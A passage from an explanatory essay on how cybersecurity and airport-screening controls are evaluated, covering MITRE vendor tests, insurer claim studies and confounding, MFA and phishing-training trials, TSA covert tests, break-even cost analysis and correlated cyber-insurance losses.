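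The test ends when the alert appears, so it can't show whether anybody would respond. Some organizations covertly test their staff to find out. *Practitioners' Views on Cybersecurity Control Adoption and Effectiveness*, an Oxford survey by Axon, Erola and colleagues (2021), quotes one security practitioner who complained that "logs get logged but not looked into".

For similar reasons, *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, the review of 18 studies of security controls, left out research on purely technical outcomes, such as whether an antivirus program detects particular strains of malware. It accepted only outcomes that matter to the organization as a whole, measured on real systems that face real attackers. MITRE's results would meet neither requirement. They could help explain why one company suffers fewer incidents than another, but only after someone had compared the companies' incidents.

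### Vendors leave the test

Participation is voluntary and has fallen sharply. Techzine counts 30 vendors in 2022, 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025.

Microsoft was the first large vendor to announce that it would skip the 2025 round. Selvaraj (2025), in *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*, wrote on June 13 that the company wanted to focus on its internal security program and on new products. SentinelOne (2025) and Palo Alto Networks followed in September and gave much the same explanation. All three praised MITRE's work.

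Clancy accepted that taking part requires a lot of staff time, but he also gave other explanations. He said MITRE tries to make each round harder than the last and may have gone too far in 2025. It had also stopped holding an annual forum where vendors helped set the test's objectives. A product manager at another vendor, ManageEngine, mentioned the new count of alerts and the addition of cloud systems, which the test hadn't covered before. Igal Gofman, a director of engineering at CrowdStrike, which took part in 2025, called the evaluations "vendor theater" in which companies spent heavily on publicity instead of security.

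None of the three companies said it feared a bad result. But whatever their actual reasons were, a vendor that already advertises a perfect score has little to gain from a harder test.

MITRE's participant lists show that 11 of the 19 vendors from 2024 were missing in 2025, including Cisco, Check Point and Bitdefender, while three others joined. If vendors stay away when they expect to do badly, the average score can rise without any product improving. Customers also can't use the results to compare a participant with Microsoft's product, which they may already have.

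Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, an analysis of the 2025 round, still strongly supports independent tests because customers often can't see how a security product works. That seems right to me, since the main alternative is the vendor's own account. Shen and colleagues could correct CrowdStrike's claim only because MITRE had published the results for every substep.

In March 2026 MITRE advertised that year's round as having "a unified scoring framework, and no vendor-controlled results", and it had already promised to bring back the vendor forum. The two plans conflict, since the forum lets vendors influence the contents of a test whose results they aren't supposed to control. A single scoring system should make selective claims harder. To build one, MITRE will have to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed step, which depends on what each costs a company. Field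 Effect (2026), a Canadian security company, announced in May that it would take part in the round.

MITRE (2026) also set up an independent council in February to support the ATT&CK catalogue over the long term.

### Human attackers in the laboratory

Researchers can start by asking the people who run security controls how well they work against human attackers rather than scripts. Axon and colleagues asked 30 security practitioners to rate the 20 controls then on the Center for Internet Security's list. Most rated every control as effective or very effective. When they could name up to three as the most effective, no control got more than seven votes. The answers therefore do little to help a company choose between controls.

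In interviews and comments, practitioners also described many controls that had failed. Axon and colleagues suggest that people were rating an ideal version of each control, which companies rarely install. One participant noticed that they had listed the controls that were easy to implement as the most effective.

Erola, Axon and colleagues (2021), members of the same Oxford group, took an experimental approach in *Control effectiveness*. They used a capture-the-flag exercise, in which people try to break into specially prepared systems and retrieve something hidden there. They wanted a better way to judge residual risk, the risk that remains after an organization has installed its controls.

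Di Tizio, Massacci and colleagues propose measuring the risk of a break-in by having people attack simulated networks under controlled conditions. Estimates of this risk usually rely instead on past incidents or on technical facts such as the number and severity of a network's vulnerabilities.

Experiments with human attackers address two of the problems with MITRE's test and observational data. The attackers can change their approach when a control stops them, and the researchers can assign the control at random because they decide which systems have it.

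But skilled attackers are expensive, so samples tend to be small. Suppose eight of ten people break into a system without a control, and four of ten others break into the same system with it. The success rate is half as high with the control, but even if the control had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 17% of the time. With 100 people in each group and the same success rates, chance would very rarely produce such a gap.

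A larger experiment could also give FAIR's percentiles a clearer meaning. If 100 people attack a control and 80 fail, the control resists 80% of a defined and tested population. An insurer would still need to know how those 100 people compare with the criminals who attack its customers.

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would measure only the chance that an attempted attack succeeds, as Google's study of login challenges did. It couldn't measure deterrence, because the participants have permission to attack and so don't risk prison.

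## What incident data and field experiments show about single controls

Records of real incidents capture deterrence and other effects that a laboratory experiment misses, because real criminals risk prison and choose their own victims. But companies choose their own controls, so if those with a control suffer fewer incidents, the control may be the reason, or the companies may differ in some other way.

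In 2021 Woods and Böhme reviewed the academic research and concluded that it couldn't yet show which security measures reduce harm. Daniel Woods later returned to the question with Sezaneh Seymour in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, the review of 18 studies. Seven of the studies were by academics and eleven were by insurers, brokers and security companies. Academics mostly have to rely on incidents that became public, whereas an insurer knows which of its customers made a claim.

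### How the controls ranked

The 18 studies measured different outcomes, including insurance claims, ransomware attacks, infected computers and hijacked accounts. Woods and Seymour extracted 128 variables from them, each with an estimate of how a control or procedure was related to an outcome. They couldn't compare the estimates directly, so they looked for controls that repeatedly ranked near the top within individual studies.

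Attack surface management ranked first. It means reducing the number of ways into a company's systems, for example by closing unneeded network ports. How quickly companies install security patches ranked second. The insurer Coalition found that customers with an unresolved critical vulnerability were 33% more likely to make a claim. Customers running software its vendor no longer supported were about 3.7 times as likely to make one.

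Part of the first result reflects company size rather than security. A company with more systems on the internet gives attackers more ways in, and it can't remove most of those systems without shrinking its business. In one study of web hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains explained 71% of the variation in abuse, such as phishing sites on their servers. Tens of security indicators explained only another 3%. The studies also defined attack surface differently. One asked companies whether they used "hardening techniques", while another counted open ports, so an IT department can't use the ranking to decide which steps to take first.

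There is less evidence on other controls. In the few studies that covered them, companies that monitored their systems, used MFA or tightly controlled administrator accounts had fewer incidents. Two insurers linked cloud email to fewer claims. At-Bay reported a claims frequency of 0.19% for companies running Microsoft's Exchange email server, 0.14% for users of Microsoft's cloud email and 0.07% for users of Google's. If the email system caused the whole difference, moving 10,000 companies from Exchange to Google would prevent 12 claims.

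Researchers also tend to study the controls they can observe. Many of the 18 studies relied on internet scans, which reveal open ports and outdated software but not whether anyone reads the logs. Woods and Seymour therefore warn against drawing strong conclusions from a lack of findings about a control. But attackers see the same internet-facing systems, which is a reason to take the top two results seriously.

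Many of the researchers had a commercial interest in their results. Microsoft and Google tested their own login protection. BitSight, which sells security ratings, worked with the insurance broker Marsh and found that its own overall rating predicted claims better than any other variable. The review reports no conflict of interest, but most of its evidence comes from the insurance industry. Woods and Seymour found it reassuring that the top two controls are tasks an IT team can do by following public advice, not products. This makes it less likely that commercial interests produced the ranking, but it doesn't show that the controls caused the difference in incidents.

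Ranking controls by how often experts recommend them can give a very different list. CACR's *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls* describes how the Indiana University center chose 12 safeguards for local governments. The center gave each safeguard a point every time it appeared in three sources, including the Center for Internet Security's model and Australia's Essential Eight, which grew out of the four controls behind the 85% claim. Three of the 12 safeguards concern MFA, and none concerns installing software patches.

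### A control that works but looks harmful

Suppose a control halves every firm's chance of a breach. There are 1,000 heavily targeted firms, which have a 20% chance of a breach each year without the control, and 1,000 lightly targeted firms, which have a 4% chance. The heavily targeted firms know they are in danger, so 80% of them adopt the control, compared with 20% of the others. (All of these numbers are invented.)

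| | Firms with the control | Their breaches | Firms without it | Their breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily targeted | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| Lightly targeted | 200 | 4 (2%) | 800 | 32 (4%) |
| All firms | 1,000 | 84 (8.4%) | 1,000 | 72 (7.2%) |

There would be 120 breaches if every firm adopted the control, compared with 240 if none did. Yet in the totals, firms with the control are 17% more likely to be breached, because most of them are firms that attackers want to break into. This is called confounding. Similarly, banks suffer many attacks despite investing in the best controls.

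The table gives the right answer once it separates the two kinds of firm, but a researcher with real data usually can't tell which firms are heavily targeted. Woods and Böhme built a causal model around this problem. It explains incidents by three factors: threat (how much attackers go after a firm), exposure (how much they could attack), and security (how well the firm defends itself). Nobody observes these factors directly, so researchers have to infer each one from indicators. For security, these might include how quickly a firm installs patches and how it configures its servers.

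Even installing software updates can look harmful in studies that ignore threat and exposure. Woods and Böhme found that when studies account for both, indicators of security help explain which firms attackers compromise, especially if the study combines several indicators. However, a combined score may predict break-ins well without showing which of its components a firm should improve.

Comparing firms within one industry doesn't hold exposure and threat constant. Trend Micro's *Cyber Risk Structure* reports that organizations in the same industry differed substantially in exposure and "attack pressure", its term for threat, and that damage varied with how effectively organizations limited harmful activity. Trend Micro sells software for detecting and responding to attacks, so it has a commercial interest in this second finding. The report also states that its map of organizations' risk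 is not a predictive model.

Von Skarczinski, Dreissigacker and Teuteberg drew on Woods and Böhme's model to study 493 firms, all of which had suffered direct costs from a cyber incident. This sample can help show why some incidents cost more than others, but it cannot show which controls prevent incidents, because it includes no firms that avoided them.

Better monitoring uncovers more breaches, and even a perfect adjustment for threat and exposure would not correct the resulting detection bias. The bias distorts comparisons between firms and within one firm over time, because firms that monitor their systems well can report more breaches while suffering fewer. It is smaller for ransomware, which attackers reveal by demanding a ransom, than for data theft that victims may not notice.

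### Questionnaires matched with insurance claims

The largest differences between controls in the review come from Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*. Marsh McLennan, which owns the broker Marsh, matched clients' insurance claims with their answers to a self-assessment questionnaire. For each control, it divided the chance of a claim among companies that answered "no" by the chance among those that answered "yes". A ratio of 2 means that companies without the control were twice as likely to make a claim.

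Woods and Seymour quote these ratios for six of the eleven controls. The last column converts each into the percentage by which claims were less likely among companies with the control.

| Control | Ratio | Claims less likely by |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening | 5.58 | 82% |
| Restricting privileged accounts | 2.92 | 66% |
| Monitoring of employees' computers | 2.23 | 55% |
| Cybersecurity training | 1.76 | 43% |
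| Email filtering | 1.56 | 36% |
| MFA | 1.44 | 31% |

Marsh McLennan (2023) claimed in its announcement to have revealed a "direct link" between controls and reduced risk. But the analysis looked at one control at a time, so a useless control could get a good ratio if careful companies were more likely to have it. Suppose 1,000 careful companies have a 2% chance of a claim and 1,000 careless ones have a 6% chance, and that 900 of the careful companies and 500 of the careless ones have a control that does nothing. The 1,400 companies with the control would make 48 claims, a rate of 3.4%, and the 600 without it would make 32, a rate of 5.3%. The ratio is 1.56, the same as for email filtering.

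Multiplying the six ratios together gives another sign of this problem. If each control had the effect in the table and worked independently of the others, a company with all six would be about 144 times less likely to make a claim than a company with none. It is more plausible that the ratios overlap, because companies that harden their systems also tend to use other controls, such as restricting privileged accounts and training staff.

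Researchers can check for confounding by looking at an outcome that the control shouldn't affect. MFA doesn't help a company restore its files after a ransomware attack. Yet in a study by the security firms Arete and Cyentia, 69% of victims with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81% of victims without it. Woods and Seymour suggest that companies with MFA may have better security in general, which also helps them recover. The same advantage could easily reduce the number of claims they make.

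Self-reporting can bias the ratios in the opposite direction. Suppose a control cuts the chance of a claim from 4% to 1%, a ratio of 4, but 30% of the companies that report having the control don't really use it. The chance of a claim among all the companies that report having it is then 1.9%, and the measured ratio falls to about 2.1. Companies have some reason to exaggerate, because good answers can help them get insurance.

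The ratios are more useful for setting insurance prices than for choosing controls. If companies that harden their systems make far fewer claims, an insurer can charge them less, whatever the reason. But a company that starts hardening its systems needs to know how much its own risk will fall, which could be much less than 82%. Marsh McLennan advises clients on both insurance and controls.

### MFA for an account and for a company

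Microsoft's study of MFA, by Meyer and colleagues, also compared groups that hadn't been formed at random, but found a much larger difference. Its takeover rates imply that accounts without MFA were about 127 times as likely to be taken over as accounts with it, compared with a ratio of 1.44 in Marsh McLennan's data on companies.

Confounding is a much less convincing explanation for a ratio of 127. Suppose accounts without MFA would have suffered ten times as many takeovers because their owners were careless in other ways. MFA would still have prevented about 92% of takeovers. The estimate would also be 92% if the accounts had been alike but the study had missed nine out of ten takeovers of accounts with MFA. Both errors together would lower it to about 22%, but nothing suggests that either was that large.

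Chance isn't a serious concern either. Meyer and colleagues give 95% intervals for the shares of takeovers that their review caught. Even the least favorable values in these intervals give a reduction of about 98.9%, close to the published 99.22%.

Their separate test of 7,861 accounts with leaked passwords deals with confounding more directly. MFA stopped 98.6% of the attacks on these accounts. Each attacker had the correct password, which would normally have been enough to get in without MFA, so there is little need for a comparison group. But the result depends on reviewers noticing when an intruder got past MFA, and a skilled intruder might look like the account's owner.

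The two studies are strong evidence that MFA protects an account from common attacks. They don't show that a company that adopts MFA will suffer 99% fewer incidents, because many incidents don't involve a stolen password. If stolen passwords were behind 31% of insurance claims, and MFA stopped 99% of those cases, companies with MFA would be about 31% less likely to make a claim. That matches Marsh McLennan's ratio of 1.44, so the results for accounts and companies could both be right. The 31% share of claims is hypothetical, and gaps in MFA coverage or more capable attackers could also explain the smaller effect for companies.

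### A randomized trial of phishing training

Phishing training is one of the few security controls that researchers have tested in large randomized trials. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analyzes an eight-month trial in 2023 with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a US hospital system. The organization sent each employee a fake phishing email about once a month. Employees who clicked the link saw a training page or, if they were in the control group, an error message.

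The organization randomly assigned employees to a control group or to one of four kinds of training, with about 3,950 people in each group. Two kinds gave general advice, one as a page to read and the other as an interactive exercise. The other two used the same formats to explain the warning signs in the email the employee had just fallen for. The organization also varied the order of the emails so that differences between them wouldn't distort the comparison.

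Training made little difference. Across the ten emails in the trial, an average of 13.8% of the control group clicked, and the rate in the training groups was 1.7 percentage points lower. After adjusting for the email, the month and previous clicks, Ho and colleagues estimated that training reduced the odds of clicking by 9.5%, with a 95% interval from 5% to about 14%. The effect is probably real. None of the four kinds of training was consistently the best.

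The choice of email mattered far more. 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about the vacation policy. An organization that sent the vacation email one month and the password email the next could see clicks fall by 94% even if nobody had learned anything. Some earlier studies cited falling clicks as evidence that training worked, but without an untrained control group they couldn't rule out that the later emails were less convincing.

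The effect was probably small because employees barely looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of all sessions. Those who completed an interactive session later had 19% lower odds of clicking than those who received interactive training but didn't complete it. This comparison isn't randomized, because employees chose whether to finish.

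Ho and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole explanation, since employees who completed the reading-based training did no better than those who didn't. Their argument is reasonable but not decisive, because completing an interactive session required answering every question, and employees willing to do that may already have been unusually careful.

The hospital system also required all employees to take a security course each year. Employees who had taken it recently were no less likely to click than those who had taken it long before. This comparison is weaker evidence than the trial because it had no untrained group.

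According to Ho and colleagues, in another trial, which lasted 15 months and involved 14,000 employees of a different organization, people who received training clicked more often than those who didn't. In a smaller follow-up by the same research team, training reduced clicks slightly, but no more than emails that only warned of consequences for failing again.

The trial at UC San Diego Health also casts doubt on the 43% figure for training in Marsh McLennan's data. The two aren't directly comparable, since Marsh McLennan counted insurance claims and asked about cybersecurity training in general. But a program that hardly changes how often people click is unlikely to prevent nearly half of a company's claims. Companies that train their staff probably differ in other ways that explain much of the gap.

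The trial counted clicks, not break-ins, so it doesn't measure losses either. The benefit could be smaller than 1.7 points suggests, because an attacker may need only one person to click. If a criminal emails 20 employees who each have a 13.8% chance of clicking, the chance of at least one click is about 95%. Training lowers it to about 92%. But training might also lead employees to report suspicious emails sooner, which Ho and colleagues didn't study. They think money may be better spent on technical defenses, such as hardware security keys or password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website.

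### Which controls can be measured

Before analyzing the results, the research team calculated that a trial would need 2,095 employees in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. The same arithmetic shows which other controls researchers could test. If the yearly chance of an incident is *p*₁ without a control and *p*₂ with it, the number of firms needed in each group is roughly

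*n* = 10.5 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 10.5 corresponds to a 90% chance of detecting the effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. For a control that halves the risk, the formula gives:

| Yearly chance of an incident without the control | Firms needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 20% | about 260 |
| 1% | about 6,300 |
| 0.01% | about 630,000 |

An email provider could reach even the largest of these numbers by counting accounts instead of firms. Researchers can measure controls against stolen passwords because criminals try the passwords constantly and in much the same way, and the provider logs each attempt. The same is true of mass phishing and, to a lesser extent, of automated attacks on unpatched software.

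A plan for responding to a rare, targeted theft is much harder to test. Few firms face such an attack in any year, each attack is different, and the victim may never notice. Pooling insurance claims from many firms gives more data, but the firms don't count as separate tests if a single supplier's failure hits them all.

In *Cyber Security Cost Effectiveness for Business Risk Reduction* (2022), Daffron, Copic and colleagues at the University of Cambridge, working with the ratings company BitSight, used a model to estimate that improving one of four controls would reduce risk by 7% to 35% on average. They modelled ransomware, a data breach and a cloud outage at three case-study companies. A company could use the model to see how its assumptions affect the result, but it can't treat the estimates as measured effects, because they don't come from comparing incidents at firms with and without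 the controls.

A company can test whether a control would work even when nobody can measure how much it reduces losses. In Arete and Cyentia's data, ransomware victims with backups were no less likely to pay than victims without them. But the share who paid was 65% among victims who were able to recover and 84% among those who weren't. The difference may have other causes too, but a company can find out whether its backups work by restoring its systems from them in a drill, without waiting for an attack.

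## Covert tests of airport screening and the charge of security theater

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which Congress created after the attacks of September 11, 2001, performs or oversees the screening at about 440 US airports. The government tests the checkpoints with undercover red teams, who pose as passengers and try to carry mock weapons or explosives past the screeners. These tests measure how often screening fails when somebody tries to beat it, but not how much terrorism it prevents. Critics who call parts of the screening "security theater" think it prevents very little.

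### Sixty-seven failures in 70 tests

In June 2015, ABC News obtained the results of tests by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees TSA. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported that red teams got banned items through screening in 67 of 70 attempts at dozens of the busiest airports. Government officials confirmed the figures to CNN, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*. *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints* (Schneier, 2015) noted that TSA's acting director lost his post.

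The screeners caught three of the 70 attempts, or about 4%. With so few tests, the true detection rate for attempts like these could plausibly be from 1% to 12%, and even 12% would be bad.

DHS replied that such numbers "never look good out of context", according to the International Business Times. The Washington Examiner's *TSA missed 95 percent of weapons, explosives in security tests* quotes John Pistole, a former head of TSA, who argued after an earlier failure in 2013 that testers know the screening rules exactly and can hide things in ways that even the best terrorists couldn't. If he is right, screeners would catch more than 4% of real attackers. That is plausible for amateurs, but a patient attacker can also learn a lot about checkpoints by flying often.

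The inspector general's office tested 20 airports again and reported in September 2017. *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019), a statement from the office to Congress, attributes the vulnerabilities to people, technology and procedures. TSA accepted all eight of the office's recommendations but had completed only one by June 2019. The failure rate is known only from anonymous sources. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) puts it at more than half. *TSA agents routinely fail security tests, federal probe finds* (FOX 11 Los Angeles, 2017) cites two other press figures, over 70% from CBS News and around 80% from ABC News.

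The figures don't show whether screening improved between 2015 and 2017, because the sources don't give the number of tests behind the later figures, and the items in those tests may have been easier to find. *Frustrated Travelers* (Roth, 2016) reports that the inspector general had completed eight such audits between 2004 and 2016, so officials may be able to see a trend that the public can't.

### Screeners who know about the test

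TSA also runs its own covert tests, and GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) examined how good they were. In one program, staff at each airport did most of the testing, and teams from headquarters repeated some scenarios as a check. TSA introduced the check after a contractor found in 2015 that screeners did worse in the contractor's tests than in identical tests run by local staff.

GAO compared the results of local tests with those of visiting teams' tests over three six-month periods ending in early 2018, using about 15,600 tests. For checked baggage, the results were close enough to meet TSA's standard. At checkpoints, screeners detected less when the visiting teams tested them, and the gap was always larger than the standard allowed. Screeners passed every local test that GAO watched but failed many of the visiting teams' tests.

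Some screeners had probably recognized the local tests. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests. At another, a screener told GAO that the testers always used the same bag. MITRE's tests of security products have a similar weakness, although MITRE deliberately announces them to vendors. TSA reported the higher, local detection rates to the White House budget office every quarter as a measure of its performance.

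A second TSA office, Inspection, ran better tests. In 2016 it redesigned them with the help of statisticians, chose airports at random and told local managers only just before a test began. It ran one scenario 280 times, which would give a margin of error of about six percentage points if screeners detected half of the items.

Even a well-run test measures only how often screeners detect the items the testers carry. Inspection chose its scenarios using current intelligence about terrorist plans, while the office that ran the airport tests relied mainly on professional judgment about which procedures screeners tended to get wrong. TSA's own risk assessment for 2016 described 20 possible attacks through the faster lanes for preapproved travelers, but only one of the office's 30 scenarios for the following year tested such a lane. A high score on the other 29 would have been little evidence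 of how well screeners could detect those attacks.

TSA was slow to act on what its covert tests found. In 2015 it set up a process for fixing serious vulnerabilities, and its Inspection office submitted nine. By September 2018 the process had fixed none of them, though TSA had closed one after a separate policy change. Some had waited months for TSA to decide which office was responsible. The process still hadn't fixed any by June 2019, according to a later GAO update.

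The tests did lead to improvements outside that process. Results from several testing programs showed that screeners had trouble interpreting certain X-ray images, so TSA tried new procedures, such as having passengers take larger electronics out of their bags. Detection improved in the trial, and TSA adopted the procedures nationwide. This is a good use of covert tests because it doesn't require knowing how many terrorists there are.

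### What a detection rate leaves out

DHS calculates risk from how likely an attack is, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much harm the attack would do. Covert tests measure only the second. They can't show how many people would attempt an attack, how many give up because of the checkpoint, or what those people do instead.

Suppose that without checkpoints, terrorists would make ten attempts in a decade to bring a bomb onto a plane. All ten would succeed, and each would cost $1 billion. The checkpoints detect 20% of attempts. (All of these numbers are invented.)

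| How attackers respond to checkpoints | Attempts on planes | Successful attacks on planes | Total losses | Reduction in losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is deterred | 10 | 8 | $8 billion | 20% |
| Five give up | 5 | 4 | $4 billion | 60% |
| Nine give up | 1 | 0.8 | $0.8 billion | 92% |
| Nine attack other targets, at $500 million each | 1 | 0.8 | $5.3 billion | 47% |
| Nine attack other targets, at $1 billion each | 1 | 0.8 | $9.8 billion | 2% |

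A red team would report the same 20% in every row, yet the reduction in losses ranges from 2% to 92%. In the last row, checkpoints protect planes very well but barely protect the country. The table assumes the people deterred were no easier to catch than the rest. As in the FAIR example, deterring people who would have failed anyway adds no benefit.

Deterrence depends on what attackers believe about a checkpoint, so one that misses nearly everything can still deter someone who thinks it works. DHS therefore has a legitimate reason to classify its detection rates, because publishing a low one could encourage attempts. But secrecy also means outsiders can't check whether the screening is improving.

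### Feeling safe and being safe

In his 2003 book *Beyond Fear*, Schneier popularized the term "security theater" for measures that make people feel more secure without making them so.

Schneier later conceded that theater can be worthwhile. His 2007 essay *In Praise of Security Theater* gives the example of electronic bracelets that some hospitals put on newborns, which set off an alarm if someone carries a baby out of the ward. Strangers abduct babies from hospitals so rarely that the bracelets can hardly reduce the risk, but they are cheap and they calm frightened parents. Schneier thought theater helps when people feel less safe than they are, but if it makes them feel safer than they are, they may neglect real dangers.

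By the same reasoning, visible screening could have benefits even if it caught nobody. If it persuades nervous travelers to fly instead of drive, it probably saves lives, because driving is much more dangerous per mile. Long checkpoint lines could have the opposite effect.

The 2015 results alone don't show that checkpoints are theater in Schneier's sense. A checkpoint that detects 4% of skilled testers may stop a larger share of amateurs, and it also reduces risk if it deters attackers who don't then choose another target. But if defenders of checkpoints can attribute every year without an attack to deterrence, without any data, then no result could count against their claim that checkpoints work, which is the problem Herley described.

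### The case for layers

TSA tells its critics that the checkpoint is only one of several "layers of security". The agency also checks passengers' names against watch lists before they reach the airport, patrols terminals with dogs that can smell explosives, and puts armed air marshals on some flights. A red team that gets through a checkpoint hasn't beaten all of these. But layers can overlap, like the two safeguards in FIPS 65. Four layers that each stop 20% of attackers would together stop about 59% if they worked independently, but only 20% if the same attackers could get past all four.

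GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) looked for evidence on six of TSA's measures. TSA had data on how well four of them detected or disrupted threats, though some of the data were unreliable. In fiscal year 2015, for example, TSA checked all 816 million passenger records against its lists, but it had no way to measure how often the system missed someone on a list. TSA had no data on effectiveness for the air marshals or for a program that trained officers to spot suspicious behavior.

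The behavior program comes closest to fitting the charge of theater. Officers looked for signs of stress, fear or deception, such as the way a passenger swallowed. TSA cited 178 sources for its list of signs, but GAO found that 175 of them provided no valid evidence for the signs they were cited to support. The officers may still have deterred some people, but TSA had no data on deterrence for this or any other measure.

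Officials offered some evidence for deterrence. They pointed out that nobody had hijacked a US airliner since 2002, but they had no evidence that air marshals, rather than, say, stronger cockpit doors, were the reason. They also cited a 2014 al-Qaeda magazine article that advised attackers to avoid airports with a certain security measure. This is better evidence, because it shows that at least some terrorists take security into account. It is also evidence of displacement, since an attacker who follows the advice may choose another airport.

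GAO thought TSA could learn more by running simulations, or by letting covert testers choose their own method of attack and recording which measures they avoided. TSA later studied "threat shifting", or how attackers change their plans in response to the security they expect. According to a GAO update, from 2018 to 2021 TSA examined how the visibility and predictability of its measures might push attackers toward choices that suit the defenders. TSA has used the results to decide on new measures, and GAO considers its recommendation implemented. The update doesn't estimate how many attacks any measure deters.

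### How many attacks would justify the cost

John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer, avoid estimating the number of attacks. Their break-even method works out how many there would have to be for a security measure to be worth its cost:

break-even attacks per year = annual cost / (loss per attack × share of that loss the measure prevents on average)

The attacks are those that would succeed without the measure. In a 2011 paper, Mueller and Stewart applied the method to the full-body scanners at US airports, which they expected to cost $1.2 billion a year. They assumed that a successful attack would cost between $2 billion and $50 billion, and that the scanners would reduce the risk by a further 5% to 10% beyond what other measures achieved. Using the middle of each range gives

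1.2 / (26 × 0.075) ≈ 0.6 attacks per year

They concluded that the scanners would be worth their cost only if more than one attack originating from US airports every two years would succeed without them. They thought this very unlikely.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. There would have to be 12 attacks a year with the lowest loss and the smallest reduction, but only one every four years with the highest of each. The reduction of 5% to 10% is also a judgment, and it is what the two sides disagree about. Someone who thinks scanners deter most bombers would use a much larger figure.

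Comparing the break-even rate with the number of recorded attacks can also mislead, because security was already in place when those attacks were recorded. A measure that deters nearly everyone leaves few attacks to record. Like ALE, the method counts only average losses, so it may undervalue preventing a catastrophe. But it can overvalue a measure by ignoring displacement, since it gives full credit for preventing an attack on a plane even if the attacker bombs a train instead.

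Mueller wrote for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that GAO had criticized TSA's inability to evaluate deterrence. His method can't measure deterrence either, but it does show what supporters of a measure have to believe. The air marshals cost about $800 million in the 2015 fiscal year. If a successful attack would cost $25 billion (an invented figure), they would have to prevent one about every 31 years to justify that expense. It is almost impossible to check whether they do. If attacks came at that rate without air marshals, there would still be a 62% chance of none in the 15 years from 2002 to 2017. The absence of attacks that officials cited is therefore likely whether or not the marshals deter anyone, as the 3/*T* bound would suggest.

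### Keeping shoes on

DHS ended one of the best-known screening measures on July 8, 2025, when it stopped requiring passengers to take off their shoes. TSA had introduced the rule several years after a man tried to detonate explosives in his shoes on a flight to the United States in 2001. Preapproved travelers in the faster lanes had already been exempt for years.

DHS said the change would shorten waits without reducing security, because of better technology and its "multi-layered security approach", according to WTOP News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its ‘shoes-on’ policy* (2026). DHS did not back the security claim with published test results.

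The inspector general's red teams then tested the checkpoints. Their report is classified, but CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that investigators questioned whether the policy had outpaced the technology's ability to detect threats in shoes. DHS limited a key finding to 13 people, none of them TSA's leaders, so the agency responsible for fixing the problem couldn't see it. Kristi Noem, then DHS secretary, testified that all the report's recommendations had been carried out, but in March 2026 the inspector general wrote that he had received no evidence of this. Senator Tammy Duckworth demanded in April that TSA bring the rule back.

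The leaked finding is evidence that screening became easier to beat, which contradicts what DHS said about security. It isn't enough to show that the rule was worth having, because that also depends on how many people would attack this way and whether those the rule stopped would have attacked another way. The benefits of dropping the rule are much easier to measure, since TSA can time the lines.

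TSA could also have measured how ending the rule affected detection. If it had first ended the rule at a randomly chosen half of its airports, red teams could have compared detection rates between the two groups within months.

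## Why insurers struggle to price correlated cyber losses

Cyber insurers have a strong reason to measure risk well because they lose money when they underestimate it. They pool risk by collecting premiums from many customers and paying the few who suffer a loss. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss this year (invented figures). It expects 100 claims. If the losses are independent, the number will almost certainly fall between 70 and 130, so the insurer can charge each company a little over $10,000 and be confident of covering its claims.

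Cyber losses are often correlated, meaning that many organizations suffer them at once from a shared cause. Thousands of companies run the same software, so one flaw or faulty update can hit them all in the same week.

### Why more customers don't help

Let *p* be the chance that a policy has a claim this year, *n* the number of policies, and *r* the correlation between any two of them. The correlation is 0 if the losses are independent and 1 if the companies always suffer losses together. The variance of the number of claims is the sum of *n* variances of *p*(1 − *p*) and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rp*(1 − *p*). Dividing by *n*² and taking the square root gives the standard deviation of the share of policies hit:

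√(*p*(1 − *p*) × [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*])

With *p* = 1%, this comes to:

| Policies | Standard deviation if *r* = 0 | Standard deviation if *r* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 percentage points | 2.4 points |
| 10,000 | 0.1 points | 2.2 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 points | 2.2 points |

Insurers can average out losses that hit one company at a time, such as those from an employee opening a malicious attachment, by covering more customers. This doesn't work for a flaw in software that everyone uses, because the new customers use it too.

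Even a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a disastrous year. For example, 78 of the 10,000 companies might have a claim in 99 years out of 100, while in the remaining year a shared flaw hits about 2,300. The average is still 100 claims a year, but the insurer now needs about $2.2 billion on top of a year's premiums to survive the bad year. If investors charge 5% a year to keep that money available, premiums have to rise by about $110 million a year, which more than doubles them although the expected loss hasn't changed. Böhme and colleagues point out that the market disappears if premiums rise beyond what companies will pay to avoid the risk.

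The insurer also can't easily discover the problem from its own claims. It has an 82% chance of going 20 years without the bad year. It would then see a claim rate of 0.78% and almost no correlation, although its true average cost is 29% higher than that rate implies.

There were few cyber claims in the 1990s, but according to Böhme and colleagues, the industry interpreted this as a sign that risk was accumulating. Reinsurers, which insure insurers, stopped covering cyber risk in the early 2000s because they feared a "cyber hurricane".

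### NotPetya and the war exclusion

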